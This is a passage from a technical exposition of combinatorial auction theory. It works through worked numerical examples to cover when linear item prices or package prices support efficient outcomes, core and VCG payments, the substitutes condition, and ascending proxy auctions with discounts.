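Bünz and colleagues then tested some of the rules in a larger auction with eight items, four local bidders and two global bidders, each interested in two packages. With uniform values, the quadratic rule was 99.7% efficient and raised 8.1% more than VCG, even though the values were independent. The revenue loss in the three-bidder model is therefore not a general feature of core rules. With local values concentrated near the top of their range, the quadratic rule was 97.1% efficient and raised 37.3% more than VCG. The payments nearest to zero gave 2.1% higher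 efficiency and 4.0% higher revenue than the quadratic rule. Weighting the quadratic rule by reserve prices, as Canada did, made almost no difference. Pay-as-bid was 2.7% less efficient than the quadratic rule and raised 12.7% less.

The best rules all gave high-value bidders less reason to shade. These bidders are more likely to be among the rightful winners, so their shading is more likely to give the items to the wrong side. Under the quadratic rule in the standard model, every local bidder with a value above 0.17 shades by the same amount. Under the proxy rule, a local bidder with a value near 1 bids almost truthfully, while one with a value below about 0.37 bids zero. The bids of low-value bidders are further from their true values, but these bidders would rarely have won.

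## Whether linear item prices support the efficient outcome

VCG and minimal core payments are totals for whole packages. Bidders who win identical items may pay different amounts, and a loser cannot always tell from the payments what an item would have cost it. A seller may want something simpler, such as one price per item for all bidders. Linear item prices that support the efficient outcome do not always exist, and coalitional submodularity does not determine whether they do.

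### Walrasian equilibrium

Linear item prices support an allocation if every bidder gets a package it likes best at those prices and every unsold item has a price of zero. The prices and allocation then form a Walrasian equilibrium.

In the (6, 6) case, a price of 5 for each item supports the efficient outcome. B and C each buy one item and gain 1, and A gains nothing from buying the pair for 10. Any common price between 5 and 6 also works. The two prices must be equal because B and C would otherwise both want the cheaper item.

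A Walrasian equilibrium is always in the core. In the duality proof, F(p, S) is the sum of all item prices plus the largest surpluses that the bidders in S can get at prices p. In equilibrium, the seller collects the sum of all item prices, since unsold items have a price of zero, and each bidder gets its largest surplus. The seller and any group S of bidders therefore receive F(p, S) in total. This is at least w(S), so they cannot do better by trading only among themselves. Every core outcome is efficient, so the equilibrium allocation is efficient.

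Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, prove that prices which support one efficient allocation support all of them. So if no item prices support one efficient allocation, an auctioneer cannot solve the problem by choosing another. For example, when (b, c) = (6, 4), A alone creates a value of 10, as do B and C together, and no item prices support either outcome.

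### Testing for item prices by splitting packages

Suppose the auctioneer could hand out fractions of packages. A bidder who took half of one package and half of another would get half the value of each. Each bidder's fractions must add up to at most 1, and the auctioneer cannot hand out more than one unit of any item. Finding the best fractional allocation is the linear-programming relaxation of the original problem. Its optimal value is at least w(N), since the auctioneer can still hand out whole packages.

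*Linear item prices support an efficient allocation if and only if splitting packages does not raise the total value above w(N).*

Gul and Stacchetti attribute this theorem to Bikhchandani and Mamer, who published it in 1997. According to *The Equilibrium Existence Duality*, Ma gave another necessary and sufficient condition in 1998. Both conditions depend on all the bidders' valuations together, so an auctioneer cannot check them one bidder at a time.

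One half of the proof shows that if equilibrium prices exist, allocating fractions of packages cannot raise total value above w(N). The duality proof showed that a bidder's value for a package is at most the bidder's largest surplus plus the package's price, and this bound also holds for fractions of packages. Because the auctioneer allocates at most one unit of each item, summing the bound over all bidders shows that any fractional allocation is worth at most F(p, N), which equals w(N) in equilibrium.

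For the other half, linear programming duality implies that the best fractional value equals the lowest value of F(p, N) over all price lists p. If splitting gains nothing, some price list p therefore has F(p, N) = w(N). The bound then holds with equality for any efficient allocation, so each bidder receives a package it likes best at prices p, and any unsold item has a price of zero.

The (6, 3) case fails the test. The efficient outcome gives A the pair, for a value of 10. But giving A half of the pair and B half of each item yields 11, with 5 from A's share and 6 from B's.

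### Four combinations in the running example

Suppose c ≤ b ≤ 10. As shown earlier, w is submodular exactly when b + c ≤ 10. Whether item prices can support the efficient outcome depends on which bidders win in it.

If b + c is at most 10, A should get the pair. Each item must then cost at least b, or B would buy it, and the two prices must total at most 10, or A would not buy the pair. Such prices exist exactly when b is at most 5.

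If b + c is more than 10, B and C should get one item each. The prices must be equal, and they must total at least 10 to keep A from buying the pair. Each item therefore costs at least 5, and C will buy one only if c is at least 5.

So supporting item prices exist unless one of B and C values an item above 5 and the other values it below 5. The table gives one case of each kind.

| (b, c) | Winners | w(N) | Best value with split packages | Item prices | Is w submodular? |
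|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | A | 10 | 10 | For example, 4 each | Yes |
| (6, 3) | A | 10 | 11 | None | Yes |
| (6, 6) | B and C | 12 | 12 | 5 to 6 each | No |
| (6, 4.5) | B and C | 10.5 | 11 | None | No |

In the (6, 3) case, B and C together would pay at most 9 for the two items, so A can win the pair for 9 under both VCG and minimal core payments. Linear item prices cannot support this outcome. B wants only one item but would buy either at a price below 6, so both must be priced at 6 or more. The pair would then cost at least 12, but it is worth only 10 to A.

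When B and C have values 6 and 4.5, linear prices fail to support the efficient outcome because both must pay the same price. That price would have to be at least 5, which is more than C's value. Minimal core payments total 10, but B can pay more than C, for example 5.75 and 4.25.

Submodularity and the existence of item prices can be statistically independent. If b and c are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, for example, each of the four combinations in the table has probability 1/4, so knowing that w is submodular does not help the auctioneer predict whether item prices exist.

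The absence of supporting item prices also causes trouble for bidders when the seller auctions the items separately at rising prices. Take the (6, 3) case, with C dropping out at 3 and B always bidding on the cheaper item. If A stops when the pair costs 10, B wins one item and A must pay about 5 for the other, though A has no use for one item alone. If A keeps bidding until B drops out at 6, A pays about 12 for a pair it values at 10. If A foresees this and stays out, B and C win and the total value is 9 instead of 10. Teytelboym, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, call A's risk the exposure problem.

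### Three bidders who want overlapping pairs

Linear item prices that support the efficient outcome may also not exist when every bidder needs a package. Suppose three bidders compete for items 1, 2 and 3. One wants items 1 and 2, another wants 2 and 3, and the third wants 1 and 3. Each values its pair at 3 and anything less at 0.

Any two of the pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win. Every group with at least one bidder therefore has value 3, and w is submodular, as in a single-item auction. The winner pays 3 under VCG, which is also the minimal core payment.

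If each bidder gets half of its pair, the auctioneer uses exactly one unit of each item, and the total value is 4.5. By the relaxation test, no item prices support the efficient outcome. To see this directly, suppose the winner takes items 1 and 2. If nobody takes item 3, its price is zero, so the other two bidders will decline their pairs only if items 1 and 2 cost at least 3 each. The winner would then have to pay 6 for a pair worth 3. Giving the winner item 3 as well does not help, because the winner will accept it only at a price of zero.

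The lowest value of F is also 4.5, and it occurs when each item costs 1.5. Every bidder is then indifferent between buying its pair for 3 and buying nothing. But only one bidder can buy, so one item remains unsold at a price of 1.5, which equals the amount by which splitting raises the total value.

This can also happen when the bidders' values differ. Only one of the three bidders can win its pair, whatever their values, so w is submodular and minimal core payments equal VCG payments. A fractional allocation that gives each bidder its pair with weight one half yields half the sum of the three values, so supporting item prices exist only if the highest value is at least the sum of the other two. With values of 5, 2 and 2, the bidder with value 5 could buy its two items for 2 each, and the third item would be free. With values of 3, 2 and 2, no item prices support the efficient outcome.

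### Valuations that guarantee item prices

An auctioneer who knows only what kinds of valuations are possible needs a condition that covers every combination of them. If goods are substitutes for every bidder, linear item prices always support the efficient outcome and the coalitional value function w is always submodular. The proof that w is submodular used Kelso and Crawford's result that such prices exist when goods are substitutes, which they prove by raising prices step by step.

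In an ascending auction, every price starts at zero and each bidder bids for the package it likes best. When a bidder wants an item that another bidder holds, the item's price rises by a small step and the new bidder gets the item. If goods are substitutes, a bidder who holds an item whose price has not changed still wants it after other prices rise. An item that has attracted a bid therefore always has a holder who wants it. When the bidding stops, every bidder holds a package it likes best, up to the size of the price step, and any item without a holder still has a price of zero.

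This argument fails because of bidder A. If the price of one item rises too far, A no longer wants the other item either, and that item may go unsold even though its price is above zero.

The converse for item prices requires different rivals from the converse for submodularity. Gul and Stacchetti state that if goods are not substitutes for some bidder, there are unit-demand rivals, each wanting only one item, whose presence rules out a Walrasian equilibrium. Milgrom (2000), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, similarly states that if there are at least two bidders and the set of possible valuations contains every substitutes valuation and at least one other, some combination of valuations from the set has no equilibrium.

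In Milgrom's example, two licences are complements for one bidder and substitutes for a rival. The rival wins nothing in the only efficient allocation, but the prices needed to keep the rival from buying add up to more than the first bidder's value for the pair.

To construct such a rival, suppose the licences are worth x and y separately to the first bidder and x + y + s together, with s > 0. The rival wants only one licence and values them at x + t and y + t, with t between s/2 and s. Since t is less than s, the first bidder should win both licences. But the prices must be at least x + t and y + t to keep the rival out, so they total at least x + y + 2t, which is more than the pair is worth to the first bidder. For bidder A, x and y are 0 and s is 10, so a rival like B that values either licence at 6 is enough, even without C.

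With more than two items the proof is harder, and Yang (2016), in *On the Maximal Domain Theorem*, found a mistake in Gul and Stacchetti's version. Their recipe for constructing the rivals can produce an auction that does have supporting item prices. In Yang's example, a bidder values item 2 at 5, items 1 and 3 at 3 each, and items 1 and 3 together at 7. Item 2 together with item 1 or item 3 is worth 5 to this bidder, and all three items are worth 7. The recipe produces two rivals who value any package containing item 1 or item 3 at 10, and one of them also values item 2 alone at 9. Prices of 2, 1 and 2 for items 1, 2 and 3 then support giving item 2 to the original bidder and one of the other items to each rival.

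Yang's repair needs only one rival, whose value for a package is the sum of separate values for its items plus a bonus for getting at least one of certain items. Suppose bidder A is indifferent between the pair and nothing when each item costs 5. Starting from those prices, Yang's formula gives a rival who values each item at 2.5 and receives a bonus of 21 for having at least one. One item is worth 23.5 to this rival and the pair is worth 26, so the rival should win both. But the rival will buy both only if each item costs at most 2.5, since a second item adds only 2.5 to its value. The pair can therefore cost at most 5, and at that price A would buy it too.

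Because the rival is an ordinary substitutes bidder, the repair shows that no condition on individual bidders weaker than goods substitutes can guarantee supporting item prices when bidders may also have any substitutes valuation. It does not prove Gul and Stacchetti's stronger statement, in which every rival has unit demand.

### Why additive rivals are not enough

When some bidder does not have substitutes preferences, additive rivals are enough to put VCG payments outside the core, but they are not enough to rule out item prices that support the efficient outcome. If one bidder has an arbitrary valuation and all its rivals are additive, each item can be priced at the highest value any rival has for it. The bidder then buys the package it likes best at these prices, and for each remaining item, the rival with the highest value is willing to buy at that price. Every bidder gets a package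 it most prefers at these prices, so supporting item prices always exist in this case.

In the earlier example where A faced the additive rivals R, P and Q, VCG payments were outside the core, but a price of 5 for each item supports the same allocation. P and Q each buy the item they value at 8, R values neither item above 4, and A would gain nothing by buying.

This means that one remark by Ausubel and Milgrom needs correcting. They report Milgrom's result as though it were enough for the possible valuations to include all the additive ones, whereas Milgrom's own statement requires all the substitutes valuations. Two items are enough to show the difference. Suppose the only possible valuations are additive ones and ones like A's, where the bidder wants nothing but the pair. These include valuations that violate the substitutes condition, yet item prices exist for every combination:

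- If the additive bidders' highest values for the two items add up to more than any bidder would pay for the pair, those values can serve as the prices.
- Otherwise the bidder with the highest value for the pair wins. Each price must be at least the highest additive value for that item, and the total must lie between the second-highest and the highest value for the pair. Such prices always exist.

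The difference comes from how the rivals respond to prices. An additive rival decides on each item separately, so the price that deters it from buying one item does not affect its demand for the other. A unit-demand rival buys at most one item but could choose either, so both prices must be high enough to deter it. The auctioneer must therefore set prices as though the rival could buy both items, although it could replace only one winner.

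### Substitutes within a class and complements across classes

In 2006 Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang described another set of valuations that guarantees that supporting item prices exist, even though some items are complements. The items fall into two classes, which are the same for every bidder. Items in the same class are substitutes and items in different classes are complements. If the price of an item rises, a bidder never drops another item from the same class and never adds one from the other class. For example, in a sale of machines and the workshops to house them, a buyer may choose between machines and between workshops but needs one of each.

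The result is less surprising if we say that a bidder who does not get a workshop gets its "absence" instead. When the workshop's price rises, its absence becomes relatively cheaper, and a bidder who responds by dropping a machine has in effect switched from the machine to the absence, as it would between two substitutes. With this relabeling, all the goods are substitutes, and Kelso and Crawford's argument applies essentially as before.

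Bidder A fits this condition if the two items are in different classes, but bidders B and C then do not, because they see the items as substitutes. If B instead wants only item 1 and C wants only item 2, each at a value of 6, all three bidders satisfy the condition. The function w is the same as in the original (6, 6) case, so it is not submodular and VCG payments of 4 each are outside the core. Supporting item prices exist and are less restricted than before. Each price can be at most 6 and the two must total at least 10, so prices of 4 and 6 work as well as 5 and 5.

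This example shows that Sun and Yang's condition does not guarantee submodularity. The condition allows all additive valuations and some that violate goods substitutes, so by Ausubel and Milgrom's theorem, submodularity must fail and VCG payments must be outside the core for some combination of values.

The condition also explains why item prices failed with the three overlapping pairs. It requires each bidder's pair to contain one item from each of two classes, but no division of three items into two classes splits all three pairs. If bidders demanded only two of the pairs, say items 1 and 2 and items 2 and 3, then item 2 could form a class by itself, and supporting item prices would always exist.

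### When item prices exceed minimal core payments

Every Walrasian equilibrium is in the core, so each bidder pays at least as much at Walrasian equilibrium prices as under VCG. The seller gets at least the minimal core revenue and may get considerably more. Gul and Stacchetti prove the comparison with VCG payments directly.

This already happens in the (4, 3) case. Each item must cost at least 4 to keep B from buying it, so A pays at least 8 for the pair, while the minimal core payment is 7.

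Equilibrium item prices can add up to more than the VCG payments even when goods are substitutes. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example of two identical items, both bidders value one item at 12, but one values two items at 13 and the other at 20. Their VCG payments, 8 and 1 respectively, are also the minimal core payments because w is submodular. Identical items must have the same price in equilibrium. At any price below 8, the bidder who values two items at 20 would want a second one, so the price must be at least 8. The seller therefore gets at least 16, compared with 9 under VCG.

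In a similar example by Gul and Stacchetti, two bidders with the same values compete for three identical items. Each values one item at 10, two at 18 and three at 20. The efficient allocation gives one bidder two items and the other bidder one. The only item price that supports this allocation is 8, which gives revenue of 24. Under VCG, the bidder with one item pays 2 and the bidder with two pays 10, so revenue is 12. Each bidder's surplus is 8 under VCG but only 2 at item prices.

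The gap arises because a bidder's own demand can raise the price it pays. Gul and Stacchetti show that when goods are substitutes for every bidder, the lowest equilibrium price of an item equals the increase in total value from adding one more copy of it. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, a third item would go to the bidder who values two items at 20, and would add 8 to total value. That bidder pays 8 for the one item it wins because it would gain 8 from a second. Its VCG payment is 1, the amount the rival would gain from a second item.

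Charging the lowest item prices therefore gives bidders a reason to understate their demand. If the bidder who values two items at 20 reports a value of 13, the lowest item price falls from 8 to 1. The bidder still wins one item and saves 7. Teytelboym and colleagues note that bidders who want several items almost always have an incentive of this kind.

### Unit demand and large auctions

If every bidder wants only one item, the lowest item prices equal the VCG payments, as Leonard proved in 1983. Suppose two different items are for sale to three bidders:

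| Bidder | Value of item 1 | Value of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 8 | 5 |
| K | 7 | 6 |
| L | 4 | 0 |

The efficient allocation gives item 1 to J and item 2 to K, for a total value of 14. Without J, the best allocation gives item 1 to L and item 2 to K, for a total of 10. K's value is 6 in both allocations, so J's VCG payment is 10 − 6 = 4. Without K, the best allocation gives item 1 to L and item 2 to J, for a total of 9. J and L together get a value of 8 when K takes part, so K's VCG payment is 9 − 8 = 1.

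The lowest item prices are also 4 and 1. Item 1 must cost at least 4 to keep L from buying it. J values item 1 at 3 more than item 2, so if item 1 costs 4, item 2 must cost at least 1, or J would switch to it. L has no use for item 2, but its bid for item 1 determines what K pays, because without K, J could take item 2 and L could take item 1.

The equality holds because an extra copy of an item benefits only bidders other than the one who already holds the item. When the auctioneer adds the copy, some bidder may move to it, another may take the item that this bidder leaves, and so on. The original holder never needs to move, because moving would only free another copy of the same item, and the chain of moves could have started there. The others therefore gain exactly what they would have gained if the holder had stayed away and left its item to them, and this gain is the holder's VCG payment.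 When bidders want several items, the holder may want the extra copy for itself, and the argument no longer works.

Under unit demand, the lowest item prices are therefore a truthful payment rule. They are also the minimal core payments, so an auctioneer can combine truthful bidding, a core outcome and one price per item.

Gul and Stacchetti study auctions in which bidders want several items, goods are substitutes, and a bidder gains nothing from a second copy of the same item. They replicate all the items and bidders, and prove that if the number of replicas is greater than the number of items in the original auction, every bidder's VCG payment equals the cost of its package at the lowest item prices.

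Fewer replicas can be enough. Doubling Ausubel and Milgrom's example gives four identical items and two bidders of each type. Each bidder again wins one item, and the lowest item price is still 8. If any bidder were absent, its item would go to a remaining bidder who values a second item at 8, so every VCG payment is also 8. Bidders of the type that paid 1 in the original auction now pay 8, because each competes with another bidder who has the same values.

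## Package prices and ascending auctions

In the (6, 3) case, the efficient outcome gives A the pair, but no item prices support it. The auctioneer can still support it by pricing whole packages and quoting each bidder its own prices. If the pair costs A 9, either item costs B 6, and either item costs C 3, then A buys the pair and neither B nor C could gain by buying. Prices of this kind exist for every combination of valuations, and they always lead to core outcomes.

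### A linear programme over whole allocations

The test for item prices lets the auctioneer split packages in any proportions, and in the (6, 3) case splitting raises the total value from 10 to 11. Bikhchandani and Ostroy restrict the splitting with a linear programme in which the auctioneer puts weights on complete allocations, and the weights add up to 1. A bidder's share of a package is the total weight of the allocations in which the bidder gets that package.

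To give A half of the pair, the auctioneer must put a weight of one half on the allocation in which A gets both items. That leaves a weight of one half for the allocation in which B and C get one item each, so the total value is 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. A weighted average of allocations is never worth more than the best of them, so the optimal value of this programme is always w(N).

The dual of the programme is a choice of prices. Let pᵢ(X) be the price of package X to bidder i, let uᵢ be the largest surplus that i can get at its own prices, and let R be the largest revenue the seller could collect if it could choose the allocation and each bidder had to buy its assigned package. The auctioneer chooses prices to minimise

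R + the sum of uᵢ over all bidders.

By linear programming duality, the minimum is also w(N). At any prices, the bidders' surpluses and payments in an efficient allocation add up to w(N). Each bidder's surplus is at most uᵢ, and the total payment is at most R. If the prices minimise the sum, all these bounds hold with equality, so every bidder gets a package it likes best at those prices and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. Package prices support an allocation if they meet these two conditions. The revenue condition replaces the requirement that unsold items have a price of zero.

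Supporting prices always exist, because the auctioneer can set each bidder's price for each package equal to the bidder's value for it. Every bidder's surplus is then zero, and the seller's maximum revenue is w(N). The auctioneer must find supporting prices that leave the bidders more surplus.

### Why these prices match the core

The payoffs at supporting prices are always in the core, for the same reason as in a Walrasian equilibrium. In the allocation that gives a group S the value w(S), each member's surplus at these prices is at most uᵢ, and the members' payments total at most R. These surpluses and payments sum to w(S), so the seller and S together receive at least w(S).

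Every core outcome also has supporting prices. Lamy (2009), in *Ascending auctions*, gives the prices that Bikhchandani and Ostroy used to prove this. If bidder i has payoff πᵢ in the core outcome, its price for package X is

pᵢ(X) = max(vᵢ(X) − πᵢ, 0).

At these prices, no package gives bidder i a surplus above πᵢ, and the package i wins gives exactly πᵢ. No other allocation would raise the seller's revenue. To see this, take any allocation and let S be the set of bidders who would pay a positive price in it. Together they would pay at most w(S) minus the sum of their payoffs, and by the core condition the seller already receives at least that much.

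The VCG outcome therefore has supporting package prices exactly when the buyers-are-substitutes condition holds. The table applies the formula to the running example. A's price for a single item is always zero because a single item alone is worth nothing to A.

| (b, c) | Payoffs of A, B and C | A's price for the pair | B's price for an item | C's price for an item | Does the seller prefer another allocation? |
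|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | VCG: 3, 0, 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 | No |
| (6, 3) | VCG: 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | No |
| (6, 6) | VCG: 0, 2, 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Yes, A would pay 10 and B and C pay 8 |
| (6, 6) | Minimal core: 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | No |

The match between package prices and the core depends on having only one seller. Bichler and Waldherr (2017) point out in *Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges* that when several sellers trade packages, these prices do not always reach every core outcome.

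### One price list for all bidders

Quoting each bidder its own prices can look unfair, so an auctioneer may prefer a single list of package prices. A bidder's values are superadditive if any two packages with no items in common are worth at least as much together as separately. Lahaie and Parkes (2009), in *Fair Package Assignment*, prove that if every bidder's values are superadditive, the core outcomes are exactly the outcomes that a common price list can support. They also prove that no larger set of valuations guarantees that such a list exists.

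To see why superadditivity is enough, start from the personal prices in the formula above and set the common price of each package to the highest personal price any bidder faces for it. No price falls, so no bidder can gain from the change. The seller's best revenue does not rise. If bidder j has the highest personal price for each of two packages, superadditivity means that j's personal price for both together is at least the sum of the two, so the seller could already have collected that much by selling both to j. The winners' payments already added up to the seller's best revenue, so they cannot have risen.

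The three bidders who want overlapping pairs have superadditive values. With values of 3, 2 and 2, no item prices support the efficient outcome. Package prices that are the same for every bidder do support it if each pair costs 2, a single item costs nothing, and all three items together cost 2. The bidder with value 3 buys its pair and gets a surplus of 1, the other two cannot gain by buying anything, and the seller cannot collect more than 2 from any allocation.

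The theorem does not cover the (6, 3) case, because B values each item at 6 and the pair also at 6. No common list supports the outcome. Each item must cost at least 6 to keep B out, and the pair must cost at most 10 for A to buy it. At those prices the seller would prefer to sell the items separately, for at least 12. The seller could not collect this amount, since C will not pay 6, but the definition compares revenue at list prices whether or not anyone would buy.

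Lahiri (2008) proves in *Envy-free solutions, Non-linear equilibrium and Egalitarian-equivalence for the Package Assignment Problem* that, if the condition on the seller's revenue is dropped, a common price list always exists at which every bidder chooses its package in the efficient allocation. In the (6, 3) case, the auctioneer could charge 6 for one item and 9 for the pair. Lowering the pair's price to 8 would still satisfy every bidder, but the seller, B and C could create 9 by trading without A, so supporting prices don't guarantee a core outcome without the revenue condition.

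A common price list can also rule out VCG payments when goods are substitutes. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example with two identical items, the winners pay 8 and 1 under VCG, while a common list would charge them the same price. Mishra and Parkes prove that an ascending auction that always finds the VCG outcome for substitutes valuations must use prices that differ between bidders and are not sums of item prices.

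### The ascending proxy auction

If the auctioneer knew every bidder's value for every package, it could compute supporting prices directly, just as it computes payments from sealed bids. But twelve licences form 4,095 packages, and working out what each is worth can take a lot of work. Ausubel and Milgrom argue that bidders in an ascending auction can concentrate on the packages that turn out to matter, and that winners need not reveal the most they would have paid.

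In their ascending proxy auction, each bidder reports its values to a proxy, usually a software agent, which bids for it in rounds:

1. Every proxy whose bidder is not a provisional winner makes the most profitable bid it has not yet made, if any profitable bid remains.
2. The auctioneer looks at all bids so far, including those from earlier rounds, and chooses the combination with the largest sum, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. These bidders become the provisional winners.
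3. When no proxy makes a new bid, the auction ends and the winners pay their bids.

A proxy starts by trying to get its bidder the largest possible surplus and lowers this target by one step whenever the bidder is losing. If the target is πᵢ, the proxy's highest bid so far for package X is max(vᵢ(X) − πᵢ, 0), to within one step. This is the formula for supporting prices, so the auction is a search for package prices that starts at zero.

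The table shows two runs of the auction with very small bid increments. B and C bid the same amount for either item. They both raise their bids whenever A's bid is ahead, and A raises its bid whenever the sum of theirs is ahead.

| (b, c) | A's bid for the pair | B's bid | C's bid | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | C reaches its value and stops |
| (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | 3 | B stops too, and A wins and pays 7 |
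| (6, 6) | 8 | 4 | 4 | B and C have reached their VCG payments, but A goes on bidding |
| (6, 6) | 10 | 5 | 5 | A stops, and B and C win and pay 5 each |

With (4, 3), A pays its VCG payment. With (6, 6), B and C each pay about 1 more than under VCG, and their total payment of 10 is the minimal core revenue.

C's bid of 3 remains valid after C stops bidding, so the auctioneer can still combine it with B's later bids. In the (6, 3) case, B alone raises its bid from 3 to 6, and A wins when its bid reaches 9. A never risks winning only one item, as it would if the seller auctioned the items separately.

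The auction always ends in the core of the reported values. In every round, a group S can offer the seller w(S) minus the sum of its members' targets. The current revenue is the largest such offer, so the seller and a group can't jointly earn more than the current revenue plus that group's targets. Early in the auction, the targets are too high for every bidder to reach. When the bidding stops, every bidder gets its target, so the payoffs are in the core.

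### What coalitional submodularity adds

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if w is submodular and everyone reports truthfully, the proxy auction ends at VCG payments. Suppose bidder i's target payoff has fallen slightly below its marginal contribution mᵢ, and consider any group S that does not include i. By submodularity, adding i raises the value of S by at least mᵢ, which is more than i asks for, so the larger group can offer the seller more than S can. The best offer therefore always comes from a group that includes i, so i is a provisional winner and stops raising its bid. Its final payoff is at least mᵢ, to within one bid increment, and no core payoff exceeds mᵢ.

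In the (6, 6) case, when B bids 4, its target reaches its marginal contribution of 2. But B adds nothing to the value of A alone, so A's offer of more than 8 does not improve if B joins. B is no longer a provisional winner and has to raise its bid.

Submodularity also makes truthful reporting a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing only its own report. Under any core rule, bidder i cannot get more than mᵢ by misreporting when the others are truthful, and with submodularity it already gets mᵢ by being truthful. If the auctioneer accepts only substitutes valuations, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for a bidder whose own valuation satisfies the substitutes condition.

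The buyers-are-substitutes condition is not enough for these results, even though it puts the VCG payments in the core. Lamy gives an example with two identical items and four bidders:

- Bidder 1 wants one item, at a value of 10.
- Bidders 2 and 3 each value one item at 4 and two at 8.
- Bidder 4 wants only the pair, at a value of 7.

Bidder 1 and one of bidders 2 and 3 should win. The VCG payments are 4 each, and they are in the core because nobody would pay more than 8 for both items. But in an ascending auction with steps of 1, bidder 1 pays 6. Late in the auction, bidder 4 leads with a bid of 7, and the other three raise their bids, bidder 1 from 5 to 6. Bidders 2 and 3 then push each other's bids for a single item up to 4. A bid of 4 from bidder 1 would now be enough to beat bidder 4, but bidder 1 cannot take back its higher bid. The coalitional value function is not submodular, since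 bidder 1 adds 3 when only bidder 4 is present but 6 once bidder 2 has joined.

This example also contradicts the claim in Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 draft that straightforward bidding always ends at the lowest core revenue, since revenue here is 10 and the minimum is 8. Their later chapter, *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, includes a spectrum example in which a winner whose VCG payment is zero probably pays a positive price under straightforward bidding.

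### Limits of a single rising price path

The positive result for the proxy auction also holds for the ascending auction in *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects* (de Vries, Schummer and Vohra, 2007). In each round, bidders name all the packages they like best at current prices. The auctioneer finds a group of bidders whose demands it cannot all meet, but could meet if any one of them left, and raises those bidders' prices for the packages they named. If w is submodular, the auction ends at VCG payments, whichever such group the auctioneer picks in each round.

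de Vries and colleagues also prove that ascending auctions cannot do this for all valuations. They consider auctions that meet three conditions:

- There is one set of prices, which may differ between bidders and packages but never fall.
- The prices depend only on which packages the bidders ask for as the auction proceeds.
- Each bidder ends with a package it likes best at the final prices and pays its final price for that package.

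Suppose there are two items and at least three bidders, and one bidder's valuation violates the substitutes condition. Then there are sets of substitutes valuations for the other bidders such that no auction of this kind ends at VCG payments for every combination of valuations from those sets.

The proof applies to bidder A, who values the two items together at 10 and either alone at 0. Suppose B wants only item 2, at a value of 10, and C values either item at c, where 0 < c ≤ 10. C should get item 1 and B item 2. C's VCG payment is 0, because A and B could achieve a total value of only 10 without C, and B already gets 10 when C takes part. B's VCG payment is 10 − c. Since C must end up paying nothing and prices never fall, C's price for item 1 must stay at zero. C can then always get a surplus of c from item 1, so the auctioneer cannot learn c from C's choices, but needs to know it to charge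 B the right amount.

The theorem rules out an ascending auction that finds VCG payments for every combination in the set. An ascending auction can still find them in some cases where a bidder's valuation violates the substitutes condition, as the proxy auction does in the (4, 3) case, where A's valuation violates it.

Lamy proves the stronger result that no auction meeting the three conditions always ends at a bidder-optimal core outcome, even if the VCG outcome is in the core for every possible valuation profile. The auctioneer has to raise some prices to learn which allocation is efficient, and may then learn that it should not have raised them.

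### Discounts after the clock stops

Mishra and Parkes relax the condition that bidders pay their final prices. In their auction, prices still rise along a single path, but the auctioneer gives the winners discounts at the end. The prices must keep rising until they support an efficient allocation for all bidders and would also support one if any single bidder were absent. Mishra and Parkes call these universal competitive equilibrium prices. Bidder i then gets a discount equal to

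the seller's best revenue at the final prices − the seller's best revenue at those prices without i.

This discount leaves each bidder its marginal contribution. Because the prices support an efficient allocation, w(N) is the seller's best revenue plus every bidder's surplus at those prices. For the same reason, w(N∖i) is the best revenue without i plus the surpluses of the others. Their difference, mᵢ, is i's surplus at the final prices plus its discount. Mishra and Parkes also prove the converse, that the auctioneer cannot work out every VCG payment from any other supporting prices.

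In the (6, 6) case, the proxy auction stops when A's price is 10 and B's and C's are 5. Without B, the efficient outcome gives A the pair, but these prices do not support it because C would still want an item at 5. The auctioneer therefore has to raise C's price to 6, and B's for the same reason. The seller's best revenue is now 12, or 10 if either B or C is removed, so B and C each get a discount of 2 and pay 4, their VCG payment.

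Bidders do not always have to reveal their full values. In Mishra and Parkes's earlier example, buyer 1 values item 1 at 3, buyer 2 values item 2 at 6, and buyer 3 would pay 4 for both. The auction stops when buyer 1's price is 2 and buyer 2's is 4. The seller's maximum revenue at these prices is 6, and it falls to 4 if either buyer 1 or buyer 2 is removed. Each therefore gets a discount of 2, so buyer 1 pays 0 and buyer 2 pays 2.

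Truthful bidding is an ex post Nash equilibrium in this auction, meaning it is best for each bidder whatever the others' values are, as long as the others also bid truthfully. This equilibrium requires rules that keep a bidder's choices consistent with some valuation. A bidder who asks for a package must keep asking for it in later rounds and also ask for every package that contains it.

If the buyers-are-substitutes condition holds, the auctioneer can stop as soon as the prices support the efficient allocation for all bidders, because the discounts then give VCG payments. In Lamy's four-bidder example, bidder 1's final price is 6. The seller's best revenue is 10 with bidder 1 and 8 without, so bidder 1 gets a discount of 2 and pays 4. Submodularity is therefore necessary only for auctions without discounts.

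Lamy objects to continuing the auction after the efficient allocation is known. In the (6, 6) case, B and C have already won at prices of 5 when the auctioneer asks them to go on bidding. From then on, each bidder's answers affect only the other's payment. Neither has a reason to lie or to reveal more, and bidders often prefer to keep their values private. Lamy proves that an auction that raises prices only for currently losing bidders cannot always reach VCG payments, even with discounts.

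Lamy instead stops the auction once the prices support the efficient allocation, then cuts the winners' prices as far as possible while they still support it. The result is always a bidder-optimal core outcome, and the winners pay their VCG payments whenever those are in the core. Bidder 1 in the four-bidder example again pays 4. In the (6, 6) case, A would pay 10 for the pair, so no cut is possible and B and C pay 5 each. The discounts of Mishra and Parkes reduce the total from 10 to 8.
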